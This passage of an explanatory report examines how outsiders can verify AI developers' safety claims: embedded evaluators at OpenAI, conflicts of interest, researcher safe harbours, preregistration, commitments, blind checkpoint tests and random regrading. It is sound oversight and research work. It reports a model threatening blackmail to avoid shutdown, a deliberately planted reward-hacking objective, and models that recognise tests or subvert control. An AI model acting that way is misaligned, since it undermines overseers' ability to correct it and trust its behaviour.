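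OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as NPR reports in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Interviewing employees is a weaker check on a company's answers when the company picks the interviewees instead of having them chosen at random. The company could leave out everyone who knows that an answer is false, and then even 200 interviews would not expose it. An honest company may have good reasons for its list, such as sparing busy staff, but an outsider can't easily tell that list from one meant to hide something.

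### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics compare the agreements with the "employee-like access" Altman described. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read those messages might learn what staff worry about when nobody is interviewing them, and find problems the evaluator hadn't thought to ask about.

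OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

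The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pledge hasn't been met, though he welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible. A pilot can still find important problems with less access than an employee has, and OpenAI may widen access later. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

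The argument became more heated when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to drop it quietly.

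OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase that it will build on. NPR's report includes the company's defence of the programme but not its reasons for the dismissals. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed the three for supporting outside evaluation, and people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But Korbak had worked directly with outside evaluators, and anyone can check his complaint about access against the published terms, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

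By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the terms of their agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

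Outsiders can't tell whether Apollo or OpenAI is right without seeing the full contract. The public terms limit Apollo to models, periods and questions "agreed" with OpenAI, so both sides may sincerely believe their own reading. OpenAI has the advantage in such a dispute because it controls the systems that Apollo wants to examine.

Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo's access stays as narrow as Meinke says, it can at least report which questions it couldn't answer. A reader should then take "Apollo found no subversion" to cover only the part of the training Apollo had access to.

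### Conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but a company with this power could also use it to keep out a persistent critic.

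OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to a report by The Information that IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises. The two didn't reach a deal, and Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

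Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, which wanted to buy it and could become a major customer, while OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has invested in it. These ties don't prove that Goodfire's findings will be biased, and a firm that turned down $5 billion may be hard to influence. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems a fair description because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. By that standard, Anthropic's investment would be a problem if Goodfire ever evaluated Anthropic.

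Evaluators can also have non-financial conflicts of interest. Apollo helped develop OpenAI's anti-scheming training and will assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. If the models under assessment went through that training or something based on it, Apollo will partly be judging its own work. Critics can have conflicts too. Mother Jones argued that the assessments don't look independent, and its parent company has sued OpenAI, as the magazine discloses.

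Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and requiring people who move between a developer and an auditor to wait before working on related audits. They also propose standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. OpenAI's programme has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Some of the proposal's more than 40 authors have an interest in it, because they work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted it.

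None of those remedies would change who invites the evaluators. Reuters reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator who charges nothing may still want to be invited back. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should work with many developers, mainly so that they can pool their expertise. That could also make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but only if enough other companies are willing to give it access.

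## Checks by researchers the developer did not invite

Researchers can also test a safety intervention without asking the developer for special access. They don't have to negotiate for independence, as invited evaluators do, but they can use only what the developer offers everyone, usually an ordinary account and sometimes a downloadable model.

### What an ordinary account can show

A researcher with an account can measure how often the public system gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless questions, which is enough to challenge a claim about its failure rate. For example, if a developer says that fewer than 1% of fraud requests succeed, but a researcher gets harmful answers to 30 of 200 typical fraud requests, the claim is wrong for requests of that kind.

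A claim about an intervention's effect is much harder to refute. In the invented filter test, the developer reports a drop of 24 percentage points. Suppose an outsider finds that the filtered model answers 40% of a new set of dangerous requests. The drop could still be 24 points if the unfiltered model would have answered 64%. The outsider could rule out a 24-point drop on the new requests only if the filtered model answered more than 76% of them, because the unfiltered model would then have had to answer more than 100%.

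It is hard for outside researchers to tell which safeguard stopped a request. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a separate filter may have blocked it, the model may have declined, or the website may have cut the answer short.

### What downloadable weights add

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A researcher who downloads them has a fixed copy to inspect, retrain and run with or without a filter, and doesn't need an account that a company could suspend. That is enough to construct a baseline for some interventions but not for others.

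| Intervention | Baseline with only an account | Baseline with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | No | Yes, if the developer also releases a checkpoint from just before the training |
| Misuse filter | Only if the developer also sells access without the filter | Yes, if the filter can be downloaded too |
| Internal monitoring | No | Only for a monitor the researcher has, not the developer's own |
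| Training-data filtering | No | Only with a second model trained on the unfiltered data |

Developers of open models often release a "base" version that has had no training beyond pretraining. This is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of safety training because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions either. It may fail to give harmful help because it rambles, which would make the safety training look less effective than it was.

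Monitoring is the hardest to check from outside. A user may notice that the company has suspended an account, but not how many alerts there were or how many the staff ignored. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) invites people to look for jailbreaks, partly to test whether the company's monitoring detects them, but only Anthropic sees the alerts.

Training-data filtering removes dangerous text before a model can learn from it, so nobody can switch the filtering off afterwards to see what difference it made. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch on data with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a smaller, more specialised set used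 at the end of training.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. That was more than ten times better than the post-training safeguards used for comparison. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered and unfiltered models, the training data and the code, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on a public biology test with four possible answers to each question. Guessing would score 25%, so the comparison can show a drop of at most about 25 points. A more capable model would start with a higher score, so filtering could lower it by more.

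Without the released baseline, an outsider would have to train one. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the job takes about 16,000 chip-hours and costs nearly $50,000. A model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53 would need about 4,400 times as much computing, or roughly $200 million at the same price. A well-funded university group could therefore check data filtering on small models, but for the largest ones it would need the developer to supply the baseline.

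### Replications and re-tests so far

Two searches of arXiv, a large public archive of research papers, found no study that compared a developer's original figure for the effect of safety training or data filtering with an outsider's new one. Two searches are too few to establish that such replications are rare.

The closest match is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which reran post-training (the stage after a model's initial training) using the recipe that the research institute Ai2 had published. The researchers predicted that their version would match Ai2's to within the variation caused by random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that affect details such as the order of the training examples. The results agreed to within 3 points on six of seven sources. This tests whether the recipe gives the same result again, not how much safer it makes a model.

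If identically trained models fall to different jailbreaks, as in the study's title, an outsider who repeats a developer's training shouldn't expect the same individual attacks to work. Comparing failure rates over many attacks is more informative. The outsider's grader can also be wrong. In this study, the automated judge identified refusals with 88% accuracy, below the researchers' prediction of at least 90%.

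Researchers sometimes check their own findings on other models. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that a safety intervention for groups of AI agents worked in English but backfired in Japanese when the agents ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The same researchers tested two other models and found the benefit in English but not the harm in Japanese. Their check was not independent, but it showed that the paper's most striking result might apply only to Llama.

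Re-tests of published defences are easier to find, and their results are often unfavourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that re-tested TAR, a method meant to keep an open-weight model safe after hostile retraining. TAR resisted the retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 re-test of twelve published defences, found most of them far weaker than originally reported.

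These re-tests probably don't cover a fair sample of all defences, because researchers are likely to pick ones they suspect are weak. Outsiders can report selectively too, since a paper showing that a defence held is less exciting.

### When the model changes or disappears

A developer can also make a replication impossible by withdrawing the model. In 2023 Trott and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-002, a hosted model that is no longer offered, could reason about other people's false beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on 41 open-weight models, using the human answers the original team had made public. This can show whether the finding holds for other models, but nobody can now rerun the test on the original one. The example is from psychology, but withdrawing a model can also prevent researchers from replicating a test of a filter.

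Researchers can have only a short time to test a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and ended testing of it in its reward programme for biological safeguards on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope.

Unannounced changes to a system make results from different dates hard to compare. If 18 of 200 dangerous requests get past a filter in March and 6 of 200 in June, the developer may have improved the filter, retrained the model or changed the website. A researcher who wants to compare two kinds of request should send them in random order over the same few days, so that any change affects both equally. But to repeat the test a year later, researchers need continuing access to a version that stays the same, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue.

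### Suspensions and lawsuits

In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much safety testing, including jailbreaks. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. It gave no refunds, and the artist's costs soon reached hundreds of dollars.

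AI companies continue to suspend users' accounts. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that in October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j lost a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after posting about taking control of a Samsung television. The researcher denied using OpenAI's service to find or exploit flaws, and OpenAI had not confirmed what caused the suspension. Google admitted suspending some developers by mistake, according to TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’*. Some users feared they would also lose their email, and Google changed the terms of its coding tool Antigravity so that violating them affects only access to that tool.

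Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues say fear of suspension also gives outside researchers a reason to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones. The public record may therefore contain less evidence about safeguards against the more dangerous attacks.

Outside researchers also face legal risk. One American law restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Another, the anti-hacking Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that act. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes a HackerOne executive who says this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing a chatbot for bias, for instance, may not count as security research.

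### Safe harbours and what developers have adopted

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, which are protections for people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. Under the technical one, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and lets them appeal if it does. In return, researchers avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance.

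A company that promises legal protection to researchers acting in good faith shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. The company also can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a claim against them. The announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted it. Anthropic (2026) had closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne by May. That programme's record lists HackerOne's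 general safe harbour as adopted, but the entry for the AI safe harbour is blank. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic's newer programme has adopted either one.

Developers have been more willing to pay people who report flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems, including attacks that hijack an AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private programmes. One of these, for biological safeguards, now pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's programme also covers universal jailbreaks.

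These programmes help developers find weaknesses, but they measure an intervention's effect poorly. If one person finds a universal jailbreak, readers need to know how many others tried and for how long. OpenAI's public programme accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, although 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

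### Where to report a flaw

In software security, researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and give it time to fix the problem before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar system for AI. Deciding whom to tell can be difficult. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind noted that a flaw in a model can also affect every company that builds a product on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres where organisations subscribe to the subjects that concern them, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

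*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for a model's name but not details such as its version or whether the reporter had used it through a website or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

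Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a tool that sends one standard report to the developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects. It asks six required questions, plus optional ones for more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. The researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

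### Would protection shelter malicious users?

One objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, and that someone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because the company could still sue a person who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud. HackerOne's general safe harbour likewise excludes research done for extortion.

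The technical safe harbour is riskier because suspending an account is itself a safeguard. Anthropic's nuclear filter has a 5.2% miss rate. If attempts are independent, someone the company bans after three has about a 15% chance of getting a dangerous prompt through, while someone who can make 50 has a 93% chance. The information may already be out before anyone reviews that person's conduct.

Even the company can find it difficult to tell researchers from criminals. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes about 35 potentially worrying research efforts that Anthropic identified in 30 days of activity. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm, and the people in its published case studies were working scientists. Requiring university approval might not have excluded these scientists. But they had also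 tried to hide the purpose of their work, and a rule requiring researchers to describe their tests in advance would forbid that.

For biological and nuclear weapons, it therefore makes sense to limit protected testing to vetted people, preferably vetted by someone other than the developer. The objection is much weaker for tests of whether a model flatters its users or refuses harmless medical questions, because a malicious user gains almost nothing from being allowed to run them.

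## Registration, commitments, blind tests and random re-checks

A researcher with an ordinary account can't tell whether a developer changed its measure after seeing the results, or whether the graders knew which answers came from the safer model. Developers could make both problems easier to detect by running and reporting their tests differently. Most of the designs below come from medicine, psychology and cryptography, and AI developers have adopted few of them.

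### Preregistration

Preregistration would expose a developer that falsely says it planned its measure from the start. In the invented filter test, the developer would file a dated public record before running anything. The record would list the version of the filter, the model, the number of requests, the grading rule, the measure (the fall in harmful answers, in percentage points) and the result that would delay the release. The developer would then run the test, report the result as planned and explain any changes. If it instead announced that the filter makes answers shorter, readers could see that it hadn't planned to measure length. If it published nothing, the register would show a test without a result.

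The best-known evidence for registers comes from antidepressant trials. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about trials they intend to use to get a drug approved, so the agency knows about trials that never reach a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what journals had published.

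| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, but the FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. On average, the published effects were 32% larger than those in the FDA's data.

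The FDA's records didn't prevent any of this, because few doctors would have compared a journal article with them. Turner and colleagues used the records to discover the problem, but only years later. An AI register that only a regulator can see would probably have the same weakness.

Public registration may do more. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their main outcome publicly, only 2 (8%) did. Chance can hardly explain a drop that large, but other changes might. For example, ordinary heart treatment also improved, which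 left less room for a new drug to help.

In psychology, some journals review a study's plan and provisionally accept the paper before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these "registered reports" with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Registration may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt, and many of the registered reports were replications. But the 96% is still hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would succeed only 80% of the time.

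None of these studies isolates the effect of registration, and none is about AI. AI tests would also be easier to cheat on. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and ethical approval, so it's hard to run one in secret first, but a developer could test its filter overnight and register the plan after seeing that the filter works. One solution is for an outside evaluator to write the 200 requests after registration, so that the developer can't have tested the filter on them beforehand.

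Registering a test takes little more work than writing a few pages, but it can't fix a bad measure. A developer could register a test that uses weak attacks, follow the plan exactly and report an excellent result.

AI researchers preregister some of their work. Ghosh and colleagues preregistered the 52-paper review on which they based their Evaluation Cards, though the cards leave pre-test plans to be recorded in separate registers. For tests of safety interventions, public registration is still mainly a proposal, and no major developer appears to do it routinely. Developers set some limits internally. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting thresholds that would block it from going further. Outsiders could check whether a company kept to such a threshold only if the company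 had published it beforehand.

### Can anyone register an attack that has to adapt?

A red-teamer could object that preregistration doesn't suit adversarial testing, because each attempt depends on how the model reacted to the last one. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, for example, researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Aengus Lynch, the experiment's lead author, explaining that when a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers changed the scenario to close it off. Eventually Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

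The researchers might never have found this behaviour with a fixed list of scenarios. But finding it after many adjustments doesn't show how often it would happen elsewhere, and most press coverage didn't emphasise how hard they had tried to produce it. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for having no hypotheses or control conditions.

A developer can meet this objection, which is right about the search for attacks, by registering the search and the measurement differently. For the search, it would register only who attacks, with which tools, for how many hours, against which version, and what counts as success. The attackers could do whatever they liked within those limits. For the measurement, the developer would freeze the scenario or attack they found and run it on new cases, using a measure it had already registered. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*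 describes a similar split, with fixed sets of tasks to track known problems and AI agents that search for new ones.

Someone trying to get past a filter may write a request in code or split it into pieces, and the model may answer the disguised request badly. Without the filter, the attacker would have asked directly. If the developer tests the model with and without the filter using only disguised requests, it will underestimate how dangerous the unfiltered baseline is, and so underestimate the filter's effect.

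A better registered design would randomly assign half the attackers to the filtered system and half to the unfiltered one, and give everyone the same number of hours. Suppose 9 of 10 attackers succeed without the filter and 3 of 10 succeed with it. If the filter did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The attackers can adapt freely because the registered measure is how many of them succeed.

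Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI warns that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A register should therefore accept amendments, as long as each is dated and explained and the original stays visible.

### Committing to a plan without revealing it

Publishing a plan could show attackers what the developer is looking for, and it could expose the test to a later model if the plan ends up in that model's training data. The developer can instead use a cryptographic commitment to fix the plan now and reveal it later.

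The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but adding a comma to the file gives a completely different one.

1. The developer writes its plan, P, in a file.
2. It generates a random string, r, also 256 bits long.
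3. It joins the two, calculates h = SHA-256(r ‖ P), where ‖ means "followed by", and publishes h in a dated register.
4. After the test, it publishes r and P.
5. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches h.

The random string r is necessary because people can guess a plan. Suppose a rival knows everything in the file except how many harmful answers out of 200 would delay the release. There are only 201 possibilities, so without r the rival could hash them all and see which one matches. With r, the rival would also have to guess 256 random bits, which is infeasible.

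The developer can't change the plan later either, because it would need two different plans with the same hash. The best general method to find such a pair for a 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts, or about 11 billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second.

A commitment would therefore expose a developer that planned to delay the release after 10 harmful answers, got 12, and then claimed that the limit had always been 20. But it wouldn't expose a developer that made 20 commitments by publishing a separate hash for each limit from 1 to 20. If the model gave 12 harmful answers, the developer could reveal only the plan with a limit of 12 and announce that the filter had passed a strict test fixed in advance. The other 19 hashes look like random characters, so nobody could tell what they were for.

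A register can prevent a developer from committing to many plans and revealing only the convenient one. It would list every commitment under the developer's name and require the developer to reveal each plan by a deadline. If the developer revealed only one of 20 plans, readers would see that 19 were missing. Readers should ignore commitments made outside the register, because a developer could scatter those across websites and mention only one of them.

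Making a commitment takes almost no computing, but the developer has to keep r and the exact file. If someone saves the plan with one extra space, the hash no longer matches. A developer that regrets its plan could also pretend to have lost r, so the register should count a lost plan as hidden. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the developer ran the test it committed to. Proving that would require secure hardware or cryptographic proofs.

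Cryptographers have used commitments for decades, but no AI developer appears to publish them for its safety tests.

### Blind comparison of checkpoints

Even a developer that follows its plan exactly can get a misleading result if its graders expect the new model to be safer. Suppose safety training changed nothing, and the model gives 60 harmful answers to 200 requests both before and after. A grader who knows which answers came from the new model might excuse one in ten of its harmful answers as borderline. The count would fall from 60 to 54, and the training would seem to have cut the rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points. Using more requests wouldn't reduce this bias, and would make the error look more convincing.

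In a blind comparison, the developer supplies the checkpoints from just before and just after the intervention. A third party labels them A and B by coin toss and keeps the assignment secret. The evaluator sends both checkpoints the same requests, shuffles the answers and gives them to the graders without labels. The evaluator then records the failure rate for each checkpoint before anyone reveals which was which.

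The third party could also add a sham checkpoint, given as much further training as the real one, but on harmless text. If the sham training reduces harmful answers by 3 points, a 3-point reduction from the real safety training is very little evidence that its safety content helped.

Graders may be able to tell which checkpoint wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. Models given anti-scheming training, for example, may mention its principles in their reasoning, so graders should see only the models' actions when those are enough to judge them. The evaluator can also ask graders to guess which checkpoint wrote each answer. If they guess correctly 170 times out of 200, the comparison wasn't really blind.

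In a double-blind drug trial, neither the doctor nor the patient knows who got the real drug, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which can bias the result in either direction. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so comparing two versions may still be informative even if the absolute rates are wrong.

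For a blind comparison of checkpoints, a developer would have to keep the earlier checkpoint and let an outsider use it, and that version may be more dangerous than the released one. Some outsiders are starting to get this kind of access. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which a third party examines intermediate checkpoints, training data and reward signals, and its pilot at OpenAI includes selected checkpoints. Hiding which checkpoint is which would take little extra work, but blind comparison is still only a proposal.

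### The audit of a planted objective

Blinding can also test the evaluators. If a developer claims that its audit would have found any hidden goal in a model, researchers can check this by planting one and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also began exploiting the others, which it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

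Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could study the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it requests, much as a customer would.

This is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but it comes from only four teams. If they were a random sample of auditors, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. Limited access is a plausible reason for the one failure, but a single case can't prove it. The training data also contained documents about the invented flaws, and a goal that a model picked up by accident might not leave such obvious evidence.

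The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because it didn't include any models without a planted objective. A larger version might give auditors 20 models, ten with a planted objective and ten without. If they flagged eight of the first ten and one of the others, readers would have rough detection and false-alarm rates. A study like this would require training many more models and paying for weeks of expert time.

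Redwood Research published a more basic criticism, that audits of this kind don't strongly support claims that alignment assessments are reliable. Anthropic relied on such a claim to conclude, with moderate confidence, that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, and METR's first Frontier Risk Report also relied on such claims. The criticism seems right to me about goals that resist discovery, because researchers can plant only the kinds of goal they can think of and create. But an audit that fails to find even a planted goal is clearly unreliable, so planting goals is more useful for identifying bad audits than for confirming that an audit is good.

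### Regrading a random sample

Suppose a developer says that its automated grader is almost never wrong, but it has misgraded 5% of the transcripts. An outsider doesn't have to read them all to discover this. Each randomly drawn transcript has a 95% chance of being correctly graded, so the chance of drawing 59 without finding an error is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

If 5% of the transcripts contain errors, an outsider who re-checks 59 of them, drawn at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This is the smallest sample that gives a 95% chance, and it is enough whether there are a thousand transcripts or a million.

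| Share of transcripts misgraded | Random transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The developer mustn't be able to choose or predict the sample, or it could correct those transcripts beforehand. It would first publish a hash of the complete set of transcripts and grades. Someone else would then draw random numbers to select the sample, and the developer would hand over those transcripts with a way to check that they belong to the original set. An expert would grade them without seeing the original grades.

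The developer may refuse to hand over some transcripts because they contain dangerous details, and even a few missing transcripts can change the result. If 5% of the transcripts are misgraded, a sample of 59 contains about three errors on average, so withholding three transcripts could hide every error. A person with the right clearance could grade the sensitive transcripts instead. If nobody outside the company can see them, the report should count them as unchecked.

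Random samples often miss rare errors. Suppose a grader flags 4 of 1,000 runs as deceptive and misses another 4, so that the true failure rate is double the reported one. A random sample of 59 of the 996 unflagged runs would include a missed failure only about 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding one, an outsider would have to read about 525 runs. A more efficient method would be to use a second monitor to pick out suspicious runs and read those first, then read a smaller random sample of the rest.

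An outsider who finds one error also learns little about how many there are. If they find one error in 59 checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 1.7%, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 9%.

The time a check takes depends on the length of the transcripts. At five minutes each, 59 chatbot answers take about five hours to read. If each transcript instead records an agent's long task and takes two hours to read, the same check takes 118 hours, or about three working weeks. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out that evaluators are struggling to inspect the huge volume of records that agents produce, and that the automated tools they use also need evaluating. Evaluators could do this by checking a random sample of a tool's verdicts by hand.

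Researchers already regrade samples to check their own automated graders. Letting an outsider draw the sample from a developer's finished test appears to be only a proposal, but one part of it, storage that nobody can overwrite, may soon exist for other reasons. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in such storage so that investigators can trust them after an incident. That would stop anyone from editing a transcript after the sample is drawn, but it wouldn't reveal a run that nobody saved.

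### Claims that can fail

All these designs need a claim specific enough to be proved false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in "most" settings where it or its customers use them, and in "all" internal settings where the models use tools. A single unmonitored internal agent with tools would disprove the second claim, but hundreds of unmonitored uses would not disprove the first, because OpenAI could still be monitoring most settings.

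Claims like these can make up a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

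In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described this as an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, the company was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers. Transluce is due to receive some of OpenAI's safety case documents, but the public can check the arguments only if OpenAI publishes them.

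METR already rates Anthropic's risk reports claim by claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and bases the whole evaluation on claims. The developer makes specific safety claims, and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. The principles are about models that secretly work against their developers. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

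| Apollo's claim | What could refute it | What might still be wrong if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which the model was rewarded for subversion | Nobody recognised a subtler incentive |
| Strong tests and red teaming suggest no propensity for subversion | Repeated subversion in realistic tests | The model recognised the tests |
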